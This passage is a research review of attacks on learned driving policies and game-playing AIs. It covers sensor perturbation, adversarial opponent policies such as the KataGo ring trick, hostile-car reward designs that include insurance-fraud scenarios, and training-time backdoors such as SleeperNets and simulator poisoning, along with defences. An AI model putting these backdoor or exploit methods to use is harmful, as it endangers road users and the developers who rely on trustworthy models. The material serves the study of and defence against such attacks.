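The most common defense against these attacks is adversarial training, in which an attacker tampers with the observations while the policy is learning. Because the policy earns its reward under attack, training favors policies that are less sensitive to false readings.

The car-following rule shows how this can worsen normal driving. Halving the 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the car's first response to a false 5 m, but also its response when the gap really is 5 m too short. A neural network can be insensitive in some situations and sensitive in others, which eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training made their lane-changing policies more robust but reduced their overall performance. In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, Wu, Lou and colleagues retrained a policy against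 steering attacks, and it followed its path better under attack but worse without one. They avoided the loss by keeping the original policy and adding a second, attack-trained one to switch to, but then the car has to detect the attack.

A more ambitious version is IGCARL, which Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced in October 2025. Its attacker plans several steps ahead and earns reward only for collisions. The driving policy has to satisfy two constraints while it learns. Its action on an honest observation must carry little collision risk, according to the attacker's own estimates, and its action on a falsified observation must stay close to what it would have done on the honest one:

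average of |π(o) − π(o + δ)|² ≤ a small limit

The test was again the left turn in SUMO. The table gives the share of drives in which the car completed the turn without a collision, for increasing values of ε. DARRL is an earlier method of adversarial training, and FNI is the safety-oriented method that also appeared in the 2024 experiment.

| Driving policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
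|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| FNI | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

IGCARL improved greatly on DARRL, raising the success rate by 19 percentage points, from 68.2% to 87.2%. Fan and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 27.9%. At the smallest ε, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and SAC. It also drove about 4% more slowly than the fastest policy without an attack, which seems a small drawback.

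In the last two columns, however, both IGCARL and DARRL did better against the larger changes than against the smaller ones. This should be impossible for a single policy if the attacker always finds the strongest attack, because every change allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. Perhaps the researchers trained separate policies for each value, or the attacker at 0.05 missed better attacks. In either case, the 87.2% measures performance against one particular attacker, and a more skilful one might lower it. Even at 87.2%, about one left turn in eight ended in a crash.

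### Correcting the path and detecting the attack

To counter steering attacks, Wu and colleagues tried to combine the modular driver's precision with the learned driver's strength under heavy interference. In their path correction system, the conventional controller drives the car under ordinary conditions. A detector uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict where the car should be going and compares this with its actual motion. If the two differ too much, the detector switches on an additional steering policy, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning with an attacker present.

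The system cut the car's deviation from its path by up to 78% under attack. At best, a car that would have strayed 1 m would stray 22 cm, which could easily prevent a collision on a motorway. A disturbance small enough to escape the detector would leave the extra policy switched off, but the conventional controller handles small disturbances well. An attacker would presumably look for disturbances that escape the detector but are too large for the conventional controller to handle well. Reinforcement learning supplies part of the defence here, so it is not a weakness in every role.

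Attacks on cameras can also be detected. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether cameras with overlapping views agree with each other and whether each frame fits the one before. It uses only the images and needs no access to the driving model. The paper also simulates three attacks in CARLA on the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two public end-to-end models: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that add ghost objects. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, even though the attacker could not query either model or see its weights and the cars' other sensors kept working.

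That figure needs careful interpretation because the driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. A car that stops after 1% of the route therefore scores 1 out of 100 even with no collisions or offences. The tests also covered only one route of about 1.1 km. However, they were closed-loop, and the models often failed to recover from the bad frames.

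### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Planners trained in other ways are also vulnerable to similar attacks, which suggests that reward training is not what makes these policies fragile. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes successful attacks on four such planners. They use camera images to score a fixed list of candidate paths, then take the path with the best score. In one planner, the score reflects how closely a path resembles recorded human driving. Two others combine this with predictions of collisions, progress and other factors. None of the planners applies a separate safety check to the chosen path.

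Such a planner can fail abruptly. Suppose a safe path scores 2.1 and a path into the back of a lorry scores 1.9. An attacker who lowers the first score and raises the second by just over 0.1 each makes the planner choose the path into the lorry. Bouzidi and colleagues used full knowledge of the networks to find changes to the front camera image that would do this, altering each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range. The altered images look almost identical to the originals.

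Collision rates on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, rose from 1–11% to 26–51%. The two planners that also predicted collisions reached 45% and 26%, so the extra predictions gave no reliable protection. This is not very surprising, since the network that predicts collisions receives the same altered image. Targeting collisions directly was more effective, as it was in the attacks on reward-trained policies. An older attack with the same limit on pixel changes, which aimed to disrupt the network's calculations in general, caused far fewer collisions.

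The attack was much weaker when the researchers digitally added it to other vehicles in the images as a printed-style patch. One planner's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, but another's rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. NAVSIM scores a single planned path, so the rates might be lower in a closed-loop test.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning isn't the basic cause of the problem, since a planner that never learned by trial and error can also be easy to fool. Reward training could still make the problem better or worse. A reward for speed may teach a policy to leave thin margins, so that a smaller error can cause a crash. Practice at recovering from its own mistakes may instead help a policy, which would fit the way the end-to-end policy coped with strong steering disturbances.

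None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training method. The modular driver in CARLA differed from the learned one in its inputs, controller and goals. The planners on NAVSIM were tested in different scenes and under a different attack from the policies in SUMO, so their collision rates are not comparable.

In the IGCARL experiment, the researchers gave two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, the same task, inputs and reward. At ε = 0.01, the SAC policy succeeded in 99.2% of drives and the PPO policy in 41.3%, with a spread of ±31 points for PPO. Comparing a single imitation-trained policy with only one of these policies could therefore mislead someone into thinking that reinforcement learning is dangerous, if they chose PPO, or harmless, if they chose SAC.

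A fair comparison would therefore need the same sensors, networks and training scenes, several training runs of each kind, and an attacker that optimises its changes separately for each policy.

### Small policies and commercial models

The SUMO policies are very simple. In the 2024 experiment, Fan and colleagues trained each one for 12,000 steps, with at most 30 steps per drive, so its training might have included as few as 400 complete left turns. One policy crashed in 32% of light-traffic drives without any attack. By comparison, Huawei's imitation policy was trained on about 80,000 hours of driving.

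The rewards differ too. In SUMO the policy earned up to one point per step for speed and lost one point for a collision. A crash therefore lost it the reward for one step at full speed, plus whatever it would have earned during the rest of the drive. In Huawei's published reward a collision can cancel the rest of the reward, so a policy trained on it would probably keep larger margins, and an attacker would need a larger error to eliminate them.

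A list of 26 numbers is also much easier to falsify than the view from several cameras. In SUMO, the attacker can report that an oncoming car is farther away than it is. The error that a given ε allows depends on how the software scales its inputs. If it represents 200 m as 1, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 10 m. A camera-based model estimates distance from many pixels over several frames, and may be able to check that estimate against radar or lidar.

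A larger model is not necessarily safer. Changing both inputs to the car-following rule by 0.03 alters its output by only 0.024. If an output depends on a million pixel values, each with a weight of only 0.0001, then changing every pixel value by 0.03 in the most harmful direction shifts the output by 3. Large image networks let an attacker change a great many inputs at once, each with a small effect. The planners on NAVSIM failed even though they were far more sophisticated than anything in the SUMO experiments.

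Those planners are probably the better guide to a post-trained commercial model, since post-training keeps the model close to an imitation policy. The public version of Huawei's model also chooses from a fixed list of scored paths, the design that Bouzidi and colleagues exploited. In a production car, however, other software may still correct the chosen path, as it did in the trial by Wong and colleagues.

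## Hostile driving as an attack

An attacker can also drive in a way that the policy handles badly, without tampering with the sensors or the software. This takes little more than a second car and some idea of which behaviour causes trouble.

Researchers train *adversarial policies* to find such behaviour. The best evidence that these policies work comes from simulated sports and the board game Go. The driving experiments are harder to interpret, partly because any driver can cause a crash by ramming another car.

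### Winning by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had been trained by reinforcement learning for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker could not inspect the runner's weights or alter its observations, but it could play against the runner any number of times.

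Freezing the runner turns the attacker's task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

next state ~ T(s, a, v), with v ~ π_v(s)

Here, s is the current state, a is the attacker's action, v is the victim's action, and T describes the physics of the game. Because the victim's policy π_v never changes, the attacker can learn how the victim responds just as it learns how friction works. A car's policy is similarly fixed between software updates. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

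The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical position. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but did worse than before against a normal one. So the attack worked through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

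Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the original had. The new blocker had to physically trip the runner, though, so the retraining may have removed the original weakness. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) found that learned policies were vulnerable to this kind of opponent even in simple settings.

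### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially capable, but much stronger policies can also have weaknesses of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

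The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although people had used the program heavily for about three years.

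KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers, one of which beat a later version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also tried a more thorough defence, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final defender, still won 81% of games against it when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't prevent the attacks either. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which humans find easy to handle.

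This is strong evidence that a system can perform very well on average and still make gross, exploitable errors, but weaker evidence about how common such errors are in driving. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore some kinds of position. A driving policy first trained on human recordings has at least been exposed to other styles of driving. An attacker on the road also has a few seconds to set up an attack, rather than a hundred moves. On the other hand, Go should be an easy case for defenders, since the opponent has few legal moves and the whole board is visible.

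### Hostile cars in simulators

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir trained a car to crash into others in TORCS, a racing simulator. The attacker received a reward for getting close to its target and a bonus of 200 for hitting it. One target had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, while the other, a program called Olethros, used conventional predictive control.

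The attacker needed about 890 training drives to learn to hit the reward-trained car and 470 for the conventional one. Once trained, it took an average of 51 seconds to cause a collision with the reward-trained car and 22 seconds with the conventional one. The reward-trained car was harder to hit, but the two driving programs differ in so many ways that the training method may not be the reason.

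The attacker's driving was also unrestricted. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) point out in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* that in the published examples the attacker approached fast from behind, which makes a collision very hard to avoid and would put the attacker at fault.

In their own experiment, the attacker drove in front on a straight simulated motorway. It could only accelerate and brake, within set limits, and the car behind had to keep a two-second gap. They tested two car-following policies from earlier work, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. For each policy and speed range, they trained the attacker five times, each time over 2,500 drives of up to five minutes. The table gives the average number of collisions per 2,500 drives.

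| Speed range of the car in front | Imitation-trained policy | Reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In total, the imitation-trained policy crashed 11,227 times and the reward-trained one 16 times. Neither had crashed in an earlier ten-hour test with scripted traffic and emergency manoeuvres. If anything, that test made the imitation policy look safer, because it never came closer than 24 m to the car in front, while the reward-trained policy once came within 8 m.

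The imitation policy's flaw was that it kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was slowing down. Suppose the follower is doing 30 m/s, the car in front is doing 20 m/s, and they are 66 m apart. The gap is 66/30 = 2.2 seconds, so the policy accelerates. But the follower is already closing at 10 m/s and will hit the car in front in 6.6 seconds if neither changes speed. A competent human would presumably ease off the accelerator.

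This is the most direct comparison of the two training methods under attack, and it strongly favours reinforcement learning. However, the reward-trained policy also had a memory of recent events and received its own acceleration as an input. The imitation policy had neither, and either could help a policy respond to a braking car. The attacker may also have needed more training. In the 17–35 m/s range, its first collision with the reward-trained policy came after 2,451 drives on average, just before training ended.

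### Camera-based models in altered traffic

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested two much larger models, UniAD and VAD. Both are public end-to-end models that learned from recorded driving, without reward training. The platform replays a segment of real traffic and converts it into camera images, and the model drives through it. The software records the model's path, and a separate prediction model then suggests 32 paths that a nearby vehicle might plausibly take. Each path gets a score:

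score = p · cʷ · exp(−kJ), with c = γᵗ⁻¹

The prediction model supplies p, the probability of the path. Here, t is the time step at which the vehicle would hit the tested car, and J measures how jerky the motion is. γ is a number between 0 and 1, while w and k set the weight of each term. The platform then replays the segment with the vehicle on the highest-scoring path. The hostile vehicle's path is therefore selected from predictions rather than learned from reward.

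Across more than 500 segments, UniAD's completion rate fell from 87% to 40%, and VAD's fell from 81% to 41%. The models failed in cut-ins, sudden braking, junction conflicts and merges.

Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, a collision at step 5 multiplies the score by 0.66 and one at step 20 by 0.14, so the selection favours collisions that leave little time to react. The models also updated their plans only twice a second, so a car at 15 m/s would travel 7.5 m between updates.

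UniAD scored 18 for object detection on the generated images and 38 on the original photographs. The models drove on generated images both with and without the hostile vehicle, so poor images alone cannot explain the drop in driving performance when it was present, but they may have made a sudden cut-in harder to handle.

### Ramming, blame and human drivers

An attacker with a car can always cause a crash, so a collision in one of these experiments does not by itself reveal a weakness in the policy. Deliberate ramming would work on a human driver too, but the attacker would damage their own car, risk injury and probably face prosecution. A weakness is more useful to an attacker who can exploit it without those consequences.

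Behzadan and Munir proposed a reward for exactly that case:

R = C_T · (target crashes) − C_A · (attacker crashes) − distance between them

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If C_T and C_A are both 200, a crash between the two cars earns no net bonus. Making the target swerve into a barrier while the attacker drives away earns 200. Behzadan and Munir also describe steering a target off its route by exploiting its evasive manoeuvres. They tested only direct collisions.

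In the motorway experiment, the car behind hits the attacker. This could still suit someone making a false insurance claim, since people usually blame the driver behind. Braking hard on a motorway for no reason can be an offence in itself, but proving that it was deliberate may be difficult. The acceleration limits in Kuutti and colleagues' experiment keep the driving physically plausible, but not necessarily legal.

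It also matters whether a human would have avoided the crash. Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard for Go, calling a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would not. None of the driving experiments compared the system with human drivers in this way. Researchers could do so by replaying the same encounters with people in a driving simulator, though the hostile car would have to respond to what each person did.

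An easier check is to use a reference driver with unfair advantages. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a paper on adversarial training for driving, describes a rule-based expert that receives the other vehicles' exact future positions from the simulator. It brakes if it is about to hit something in front or to the side, and can accelerate away from a threat behind. If even this expert crashes, the encounter is probably weak evidence about the policy under test. If it escapes, a human might still have crashed, because a human wouldn't know where the other vehicles were going to be.

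Some exploits may not be worth fixing. Gleave and colleagues studied games with a winner and a loser partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in cooperative settings such as driving. For example, a car that always brakes for someone who pushes in is easy to delay. Making it yield less often would thwart drivers who push in deliberately, but it would also cause crashes with people who made an honest mistake.

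### One trick across a fleet

A trick that fools one human driver may fail on the next, but cars that run the same policy are likely to make the same mistakes. An attacker who finds a reliable trick against one car could therefore try it on thousands of others, or publish it for other people to use. This is arguably the main reason to worry about flaws that would be minor in a single driver.

Learning to cause a collision by practising against a real car would be slow. In the 17–30 m/s range, the attacker's first collision with the imitation policy came after 563 drives on average, or up to 47 hours of driving. An attacker could not do that on a public road without attracting attention, and a policy as robust as the reward-trained one would take far longer to defeat. An attacker would more likely practise in simulation, against a copy of the policy or a similar public model.

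The Go results suggest that this could work, particularly if a person adapts the attack. The automated attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the ring trick and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. The expert also used the trick to beat Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and transfer it to a closed one.

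Whether an attack that works on one car also works on another would depend on how similar the cars are. The same policy may run in vehicles with different brakes, tyres and camera positions, and an update may change its behaviour. An attack on KataGo's latest network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. A software update to a car could therefore stop an attack by accident or leave it working. Shared software also helps defenders, because a carmaker that finds the problem can fix every car at once.

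None of these experiments tested a trick on production driver assistance software, let alone across a fleet. The argument is most convincing for cars of the same model running the same software version.

### Finding failures before release

Carmakers can use the same method to test their own policies. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure how often an automated car would crash in normal traffic. Serious conflicts are rare, so they used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to choose when to attempt a dangerous manoeuvre. They discarded training data from moments when nothing important could happen.

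More dangerous traffic produces too many crashes, so the researchers correct for it:

estimated crash rate = average of [crash × P(x)/q(x)]

*Crash* is 1 if the car crashes in encounter x and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of that encounter in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. If a cut-in happens once in 100,000 natural encounters but once in ten test encounters, each resulting crash counts as 0.00001/0.1, or one ten-thousandth of a crash.

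In one simulated motorway test, the car crashed about once in 310 runs. After the correction, the result matched the natural rate of about one in six million. A reasonably precise estimate took about 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how the team then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The car ran Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The estimates took 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic at either site.

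The correction is misleading for security because an attacker can choose the one-in-100,000 cut-in every time, so the crash should be counted at full weight. A carmaker could use the same test runs for both purposes, but it would need to keep the uncorrected list of failures as well as the crash rate, because a system that rarely crashes in natural traffic can still be vulnerable to a manoeuvre that nearly always works.

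The tests also cover only the behaviour that the hostile traffic can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left out factors such as weather and roadside objects. Their vehicles could change lane or choose an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s², but could not drift halfway into a lane and stay there, which a human attacker could easily do.

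An adversary may also find only one weakness. In the motorway experiment, each training run tended to settle on a single way of causing crashes, which differed between runs. *AED* (2025) uses a large language model to help generate several kinds of accident. It tests one reward-trained policy and two conventional planners on simulated motorways and roundabouts, and searches separately for rear-end collisions and for crashes during left and right lane changes. This should find more failures, at least among the kinds of crash that people thought to include.

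After finding failures, engineers can retrain the policy against the adversary that caused them. *ARC* (2021) trains an imitation-based car-following policy alongside a hostile lead car, so that each adapts to the other. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains surrounding cars to cause failures, then trains a more robust driver to cope with them.

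The robot and Go experiments suggest two precautions. One of the retrained runners lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, so engineers need to mix ordinary traffic into the training, as Huawei does, and repeat the ordinary driving tests afterwards. They also need to train a new adversary against the finished policy, since KataGo could beat the old attack but still lost to a slightly different one.

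## Backdoors planted during training

Someone with access to the training process can plant a backdoor in the policy, whereas a hostile driver has to find a weakness that is already there. The backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. Ordinary tests may well miss it, because the attacker can choose a trigger that rarely occurs in testing.

### A traffic controller with a hidden trigger

Dense traffic can bunch into stop-and-go waves without any accident ahead. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backwards. A single well-controlled car can smooth the waves out. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a reinforcement-learned controller for such a car. They simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre circular track in SUMO. The original controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

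The trigger was a combination of three ordinary readings: the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. An attacker in the vehicle ahead can produce it by slowing down. The researchers chose combinations that were physically plausible and statistically close to genuine readings.

They planted the backdoor by retraining the controller on 80,000 observations, each paired with the original controller's action, and 800 trigger observations paired with harmful actions. This retraining did not use the reward, so a controller trained purely by imitation might have learned the backdoor just as easily.

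In the "insurance attack", the trigger made the car accelerate into the vehicle ahead, whose driver could then claim compensation. It worked in all 20 runs, each with different starting traffic. The original controller braked in the same situation and avoided the crash. In a "congestion attack", the car braked and then accelerated, which brought the waves back until some vehicles stopped completely.

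Without the trigger, the altered controller averaged a total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original. A developer who checked only average performance would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Two well-known detection methods also failed. The spectral signatures method looks for training examples that stand out statistically in the network's internal representation. Activation clustering divides the network's internal responses into two groups and checks whether the poisoned examples end up in one of them. The score for how cleanly the data split in two was nearly the same for the poisoned data (0.75) as for the genuine data (0.74). The test favored the defender, because both methods had access to the trigger examples, which a company that buys a finished model would not have.

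The setting was much simpler than a real road, with speeds around 14 km/h and no junctions or pedestrians. The crash trigger also occurs when the car is already close behind a slower vehicle, a situation that any carmaker would presumably test. Because the trigger consists of ordinary readings, it could occur by chance and cause an unplanned crash that exposes the backdoor. A rarer trigger would be harder to discover, but probably also harder to produce on the road.

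### What reinforcement learning adds

In supervised learning, an attacker has to corrupt the training examples or their labels. In reinforcement learning, an attacker can instead corrupt the policy's observations during training, the reward, or the simulator's response to each action.

The harm can also come long after the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. A simulated agent with a memory passes a pattern of coloured walls, then turns the wrong way at a junction from which the pattern is no longer visible. An investigator who looked only at the moment of the mistake would find no trigger.

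On the other hand, an honest reward works against a backdoor, because a policy that crashes whenever it meets the trigger loses points. The attacker has to outweigh that loss. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, showed that altering as little as 0.025% of the training data could be enough. Their method adds a fixed bonus *c* for the harmful action and subtracts *c* for any other. Ignoring the ordinary reward for that one step, the harmful action pays only if:

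2c > γ · (future reward after the safe action − future reward after the harmful action)

If a crash reduces future reward by 100 points and γ is 0.9, the bonus *c* must exceed 45. A large bonus may lead the policy to seek out the trigger, which would make its normal driving worse.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, avoid this dilemma by making the bonus depend on what happens next. When the trigger is present, the policy receives:

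r′ = [1 if it takes the harmful action, otherwise 0] − γV(s′)

V(s′) is the total reward expected from the next state onwards under the policy. Reinforcement learning values an action by adding γV(s′) to its immediate reward, which cancels the γV(s′) subtracted in the altered reward. The harmful action is then worth 1 and every other action 0, regardless of any crash that follows. A matching correction to the previous step's reward leaves the value of normal driving unchanged. The researchers prove that the best policy under these altered rewards always takes the harmful action when the trigger appears and otherwise performs as well as an unpoisoned one.

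In practice the attacker has to estimate V, but the method still worked in 100% of cases on six simulated tasks, including a motorway merge. The policies kept at least 96.5% of their normal reward. On the merge, a version of TrojDRL that altered only observations and rewards succeeded 57% of the time. But SleeperNets requires the attacker to have access to the training computer, and its altered rewards can be large enough for an outlier check to catch.

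An attacker who tampers with the simulator can plant a backdoor without access to the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the simulator occasionally displays the trigger. If the policy responds with the harmful action, the simulator ignores the action and carries on as normal. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces the policy's next few actions with random ones, which usually earn less. The policy then learns from the developer's unaltered rewards to take the harmful action when the trigger appears, and an audit of the reward code would find nothing wrong.

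The attack succeeded 92% to 98.5% of the time on three simulated control tasks. The researchers also trained policies in simulation for two real robots, with success rates of 92% and 93% and average rewards 5% and 11% below those of clean policies. After the policies were moved onto the robots, a small wheeled robot normally avoided another robot at a crossing, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. A backdoor can therefore survive the move from simulator to real sensors, at least when the simulator closely copies a simple scene.

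### Backdoors in recent driving models

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the coordinated movements of two other cars as a trigger. They trained the driving policies with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives and rewards instead of new driving. The assumed attacker works for a data-labelling supplier and can change both the recorded actions and the rewards. Poisoned drives made up 10% of the data.

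The experiment in the MetaDrive driving simulator included one imitation method (behaviour cloning) and two reward-based methods (BCQ and COptiDICE). The table shows how often the poisoned policies failed to reach their destination, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Training method | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
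| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |

On hard roads, the trigger had no visible effect on the imitation policy, while both reward-trained policies failed in most drives. However, the imitation policy already drove poorly, failing in 21% to 42% of drives even when trained on clean data. The attacker also gave the reward-trained policies false actions and false rewards, whereas the imitation policy, trained by behaviour cloning, used only the actions. The result is better evidence that corrupting rewards as well as actions helps an attacker than that honest reward training makes a policy easier to corrupt.

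An early version of the backdoor was easy to set off by accident. The policy failed in 78% to 100% of drives when the other cars made manoeuvres that resembled the trigger but did not match it. After Chen and colleagues added examples of correct driving in those situations, the failure rate fell to 13% or less. Routine testing might therefore reveal a backdoor trained without such examples, but adding them would make it much harder to detect.

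Driving models trained without reinforcement learning can also be backdoored. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on VaViM, an open-source world model that predicts the next few frames of a driving video. A second network, VaVAM, learns by imitation to plan a path using VaViM's internal predictions. The researchers inserted a delivery rider in yellow into the opening frames of some training clips but not the frames that followed, so VaViM learned that such riders vanish.

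With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider disappeared from the prediction and the planner failed to yield in 86.2% of trigger scenes. A clean model made both errors 12.5% of the time. Scores on normal scenes did not get worse, but a rider in blue also triggered both errors 24.6% of the time. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show how many collisions would have followed.

The result may matter more for a company that uses a world model as a simulator, as Momenta says it does with R7. If riders vanish from the simulated future, a policy could learn to drive through the space they occupied without losing reward. Shuai and colleagues did not test this.

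### Ways into a commercial training chain

No backdoor attack on a commercial driving product appears to be publicly known. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild" in AI systems of any kind. They had also run detectors on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, since a backdoor that nobody has triggered may leave no visible sign.

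The stages that Huawei and Momenta describe suggest where a backdoor could enter. The table is an assessment of a typical chain and does not describe either company's actual controls.

| Link | Who could reach it | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet uploads | Owners who stage scenes for their own cars, labelling suppliers, data staff | The volume of honest data, and a cap on each source's share |
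| Selection of failures | Engineers who run the search, and indirectly anyone who can stage a scene that the model handles badly | Ordinary driving mixed into the training, and checks on where selected scenes came from |
| Generated scenes | Developers of the simulator, and suppliers of its traffic or world models | Tests on real recordings and in a second, independent simulator |
| Reward code | A few engineers, or an intruder in the training system | Review by a second person, and release tests that use separate scoring code |
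| Purchased pre-trained models | The vendor, or someone who swaps the file before delivery | Signed files, and comparison with a model from another source |

A single car owner would have trouble poisoning fleet data. Wang and colleagues poisoned about 1% of their data, and the same share of Huawei's 80,000 hours would be 800 hours. An owner driving an hour a day would need more than two years to produce that much. A labelling supplier that handles a tenth of the data could poison that share much more easily.

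Searching for scenes where the model fails could give an attacker more influence. In Huawei's public experiment, fifty staged scenes would have made up 0.1% of the roughly 50,000 original scenes, but almost 1% of the failures if the model had failed in all fifty. However, a reward the attacker has not tampered with would penalise crashes in those scenes, which should help to correct a backdoor if they contain the trigger.

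If the trigger never appears in post-training, the reward cannot correct the backdoor. The penalty for departing from the imitation policy would then tend to preserve it along with other blind spots, which makes purchased models a particular concern.

An attacker could also plant a backdoor through the traffic in a simulator. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes a malicious pre-trained policy that takes part in another policy's training. It can only observe and act, like any other participant, but it acts so that the victim policy earns reward for the response the attacker wants. A purchased model that controls the surrounding cars would be in a good position to do this.

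Reward code is a smaller target that fewer people can access, but changing it could affect every training run. Yang and colleagues report that most reinforcement-learning methods for post-training combine several sources of reward, such as written rules, trained networks that score the driving, and world-model predictions. A reviewer can read the rules line by line, but a scoring network could itself contain a backdoor.

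Software outside the policy may limit the harm from a backdoor. A separate emergency braking system might stop a car that accelerates towards another vehicle, but it would not stop a backdoor from making the car brake for no reason.

### Prevention, detection and removal

*Data provenance* means keeping a record of which car, supplier or simulator produced each example and who has changed it since. Digital signatures let a company detect later tampering and trace a bad batch. But data can be poisoned before they are signed, for example when a genuine car records a staged scene. Similarly, a vendor can sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

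*Separation of duties* means that nobody can change the data or reward, start the training and approve the release alone. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code, so even a junior employee may be able to do damage. Isolating the training systems makes intrusion harder. Neither measure helps if everyone relies on the same compromised simulator, so Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect. They admit that inspection can fail, because the tampering may resemble the random variation that engineers add to make policies robust. Vehicle cybersecurity law also imposes duties concerning suppliers and updates.

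Chen and colleagues tested defences that act during training. Smoothing the recorded trajectories cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the car brake, but the rate stayed at 100% when it made the car turn left. Limiting the influence of individual examples and adding random noise to the learning process left the rate at 100% for both backdoors.

A *trigger search* works backwards from a harmful output to find an input that causes it. According to Reese and colleagues, this was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, but it needs a great deal of computing. Searching for a patch in an image is easier than searching for a sequence of movements. If two nearby cars can each take one of five actions every second, there are 25⁵, or almost ten million, possible five-second sequences, before counting different speeds, positions and road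 layouts. A search need not try them all, and adversarial policies might find some triggers by accident. However, they might equally find an exploitable shortcut that the model learned without anyone planting it.

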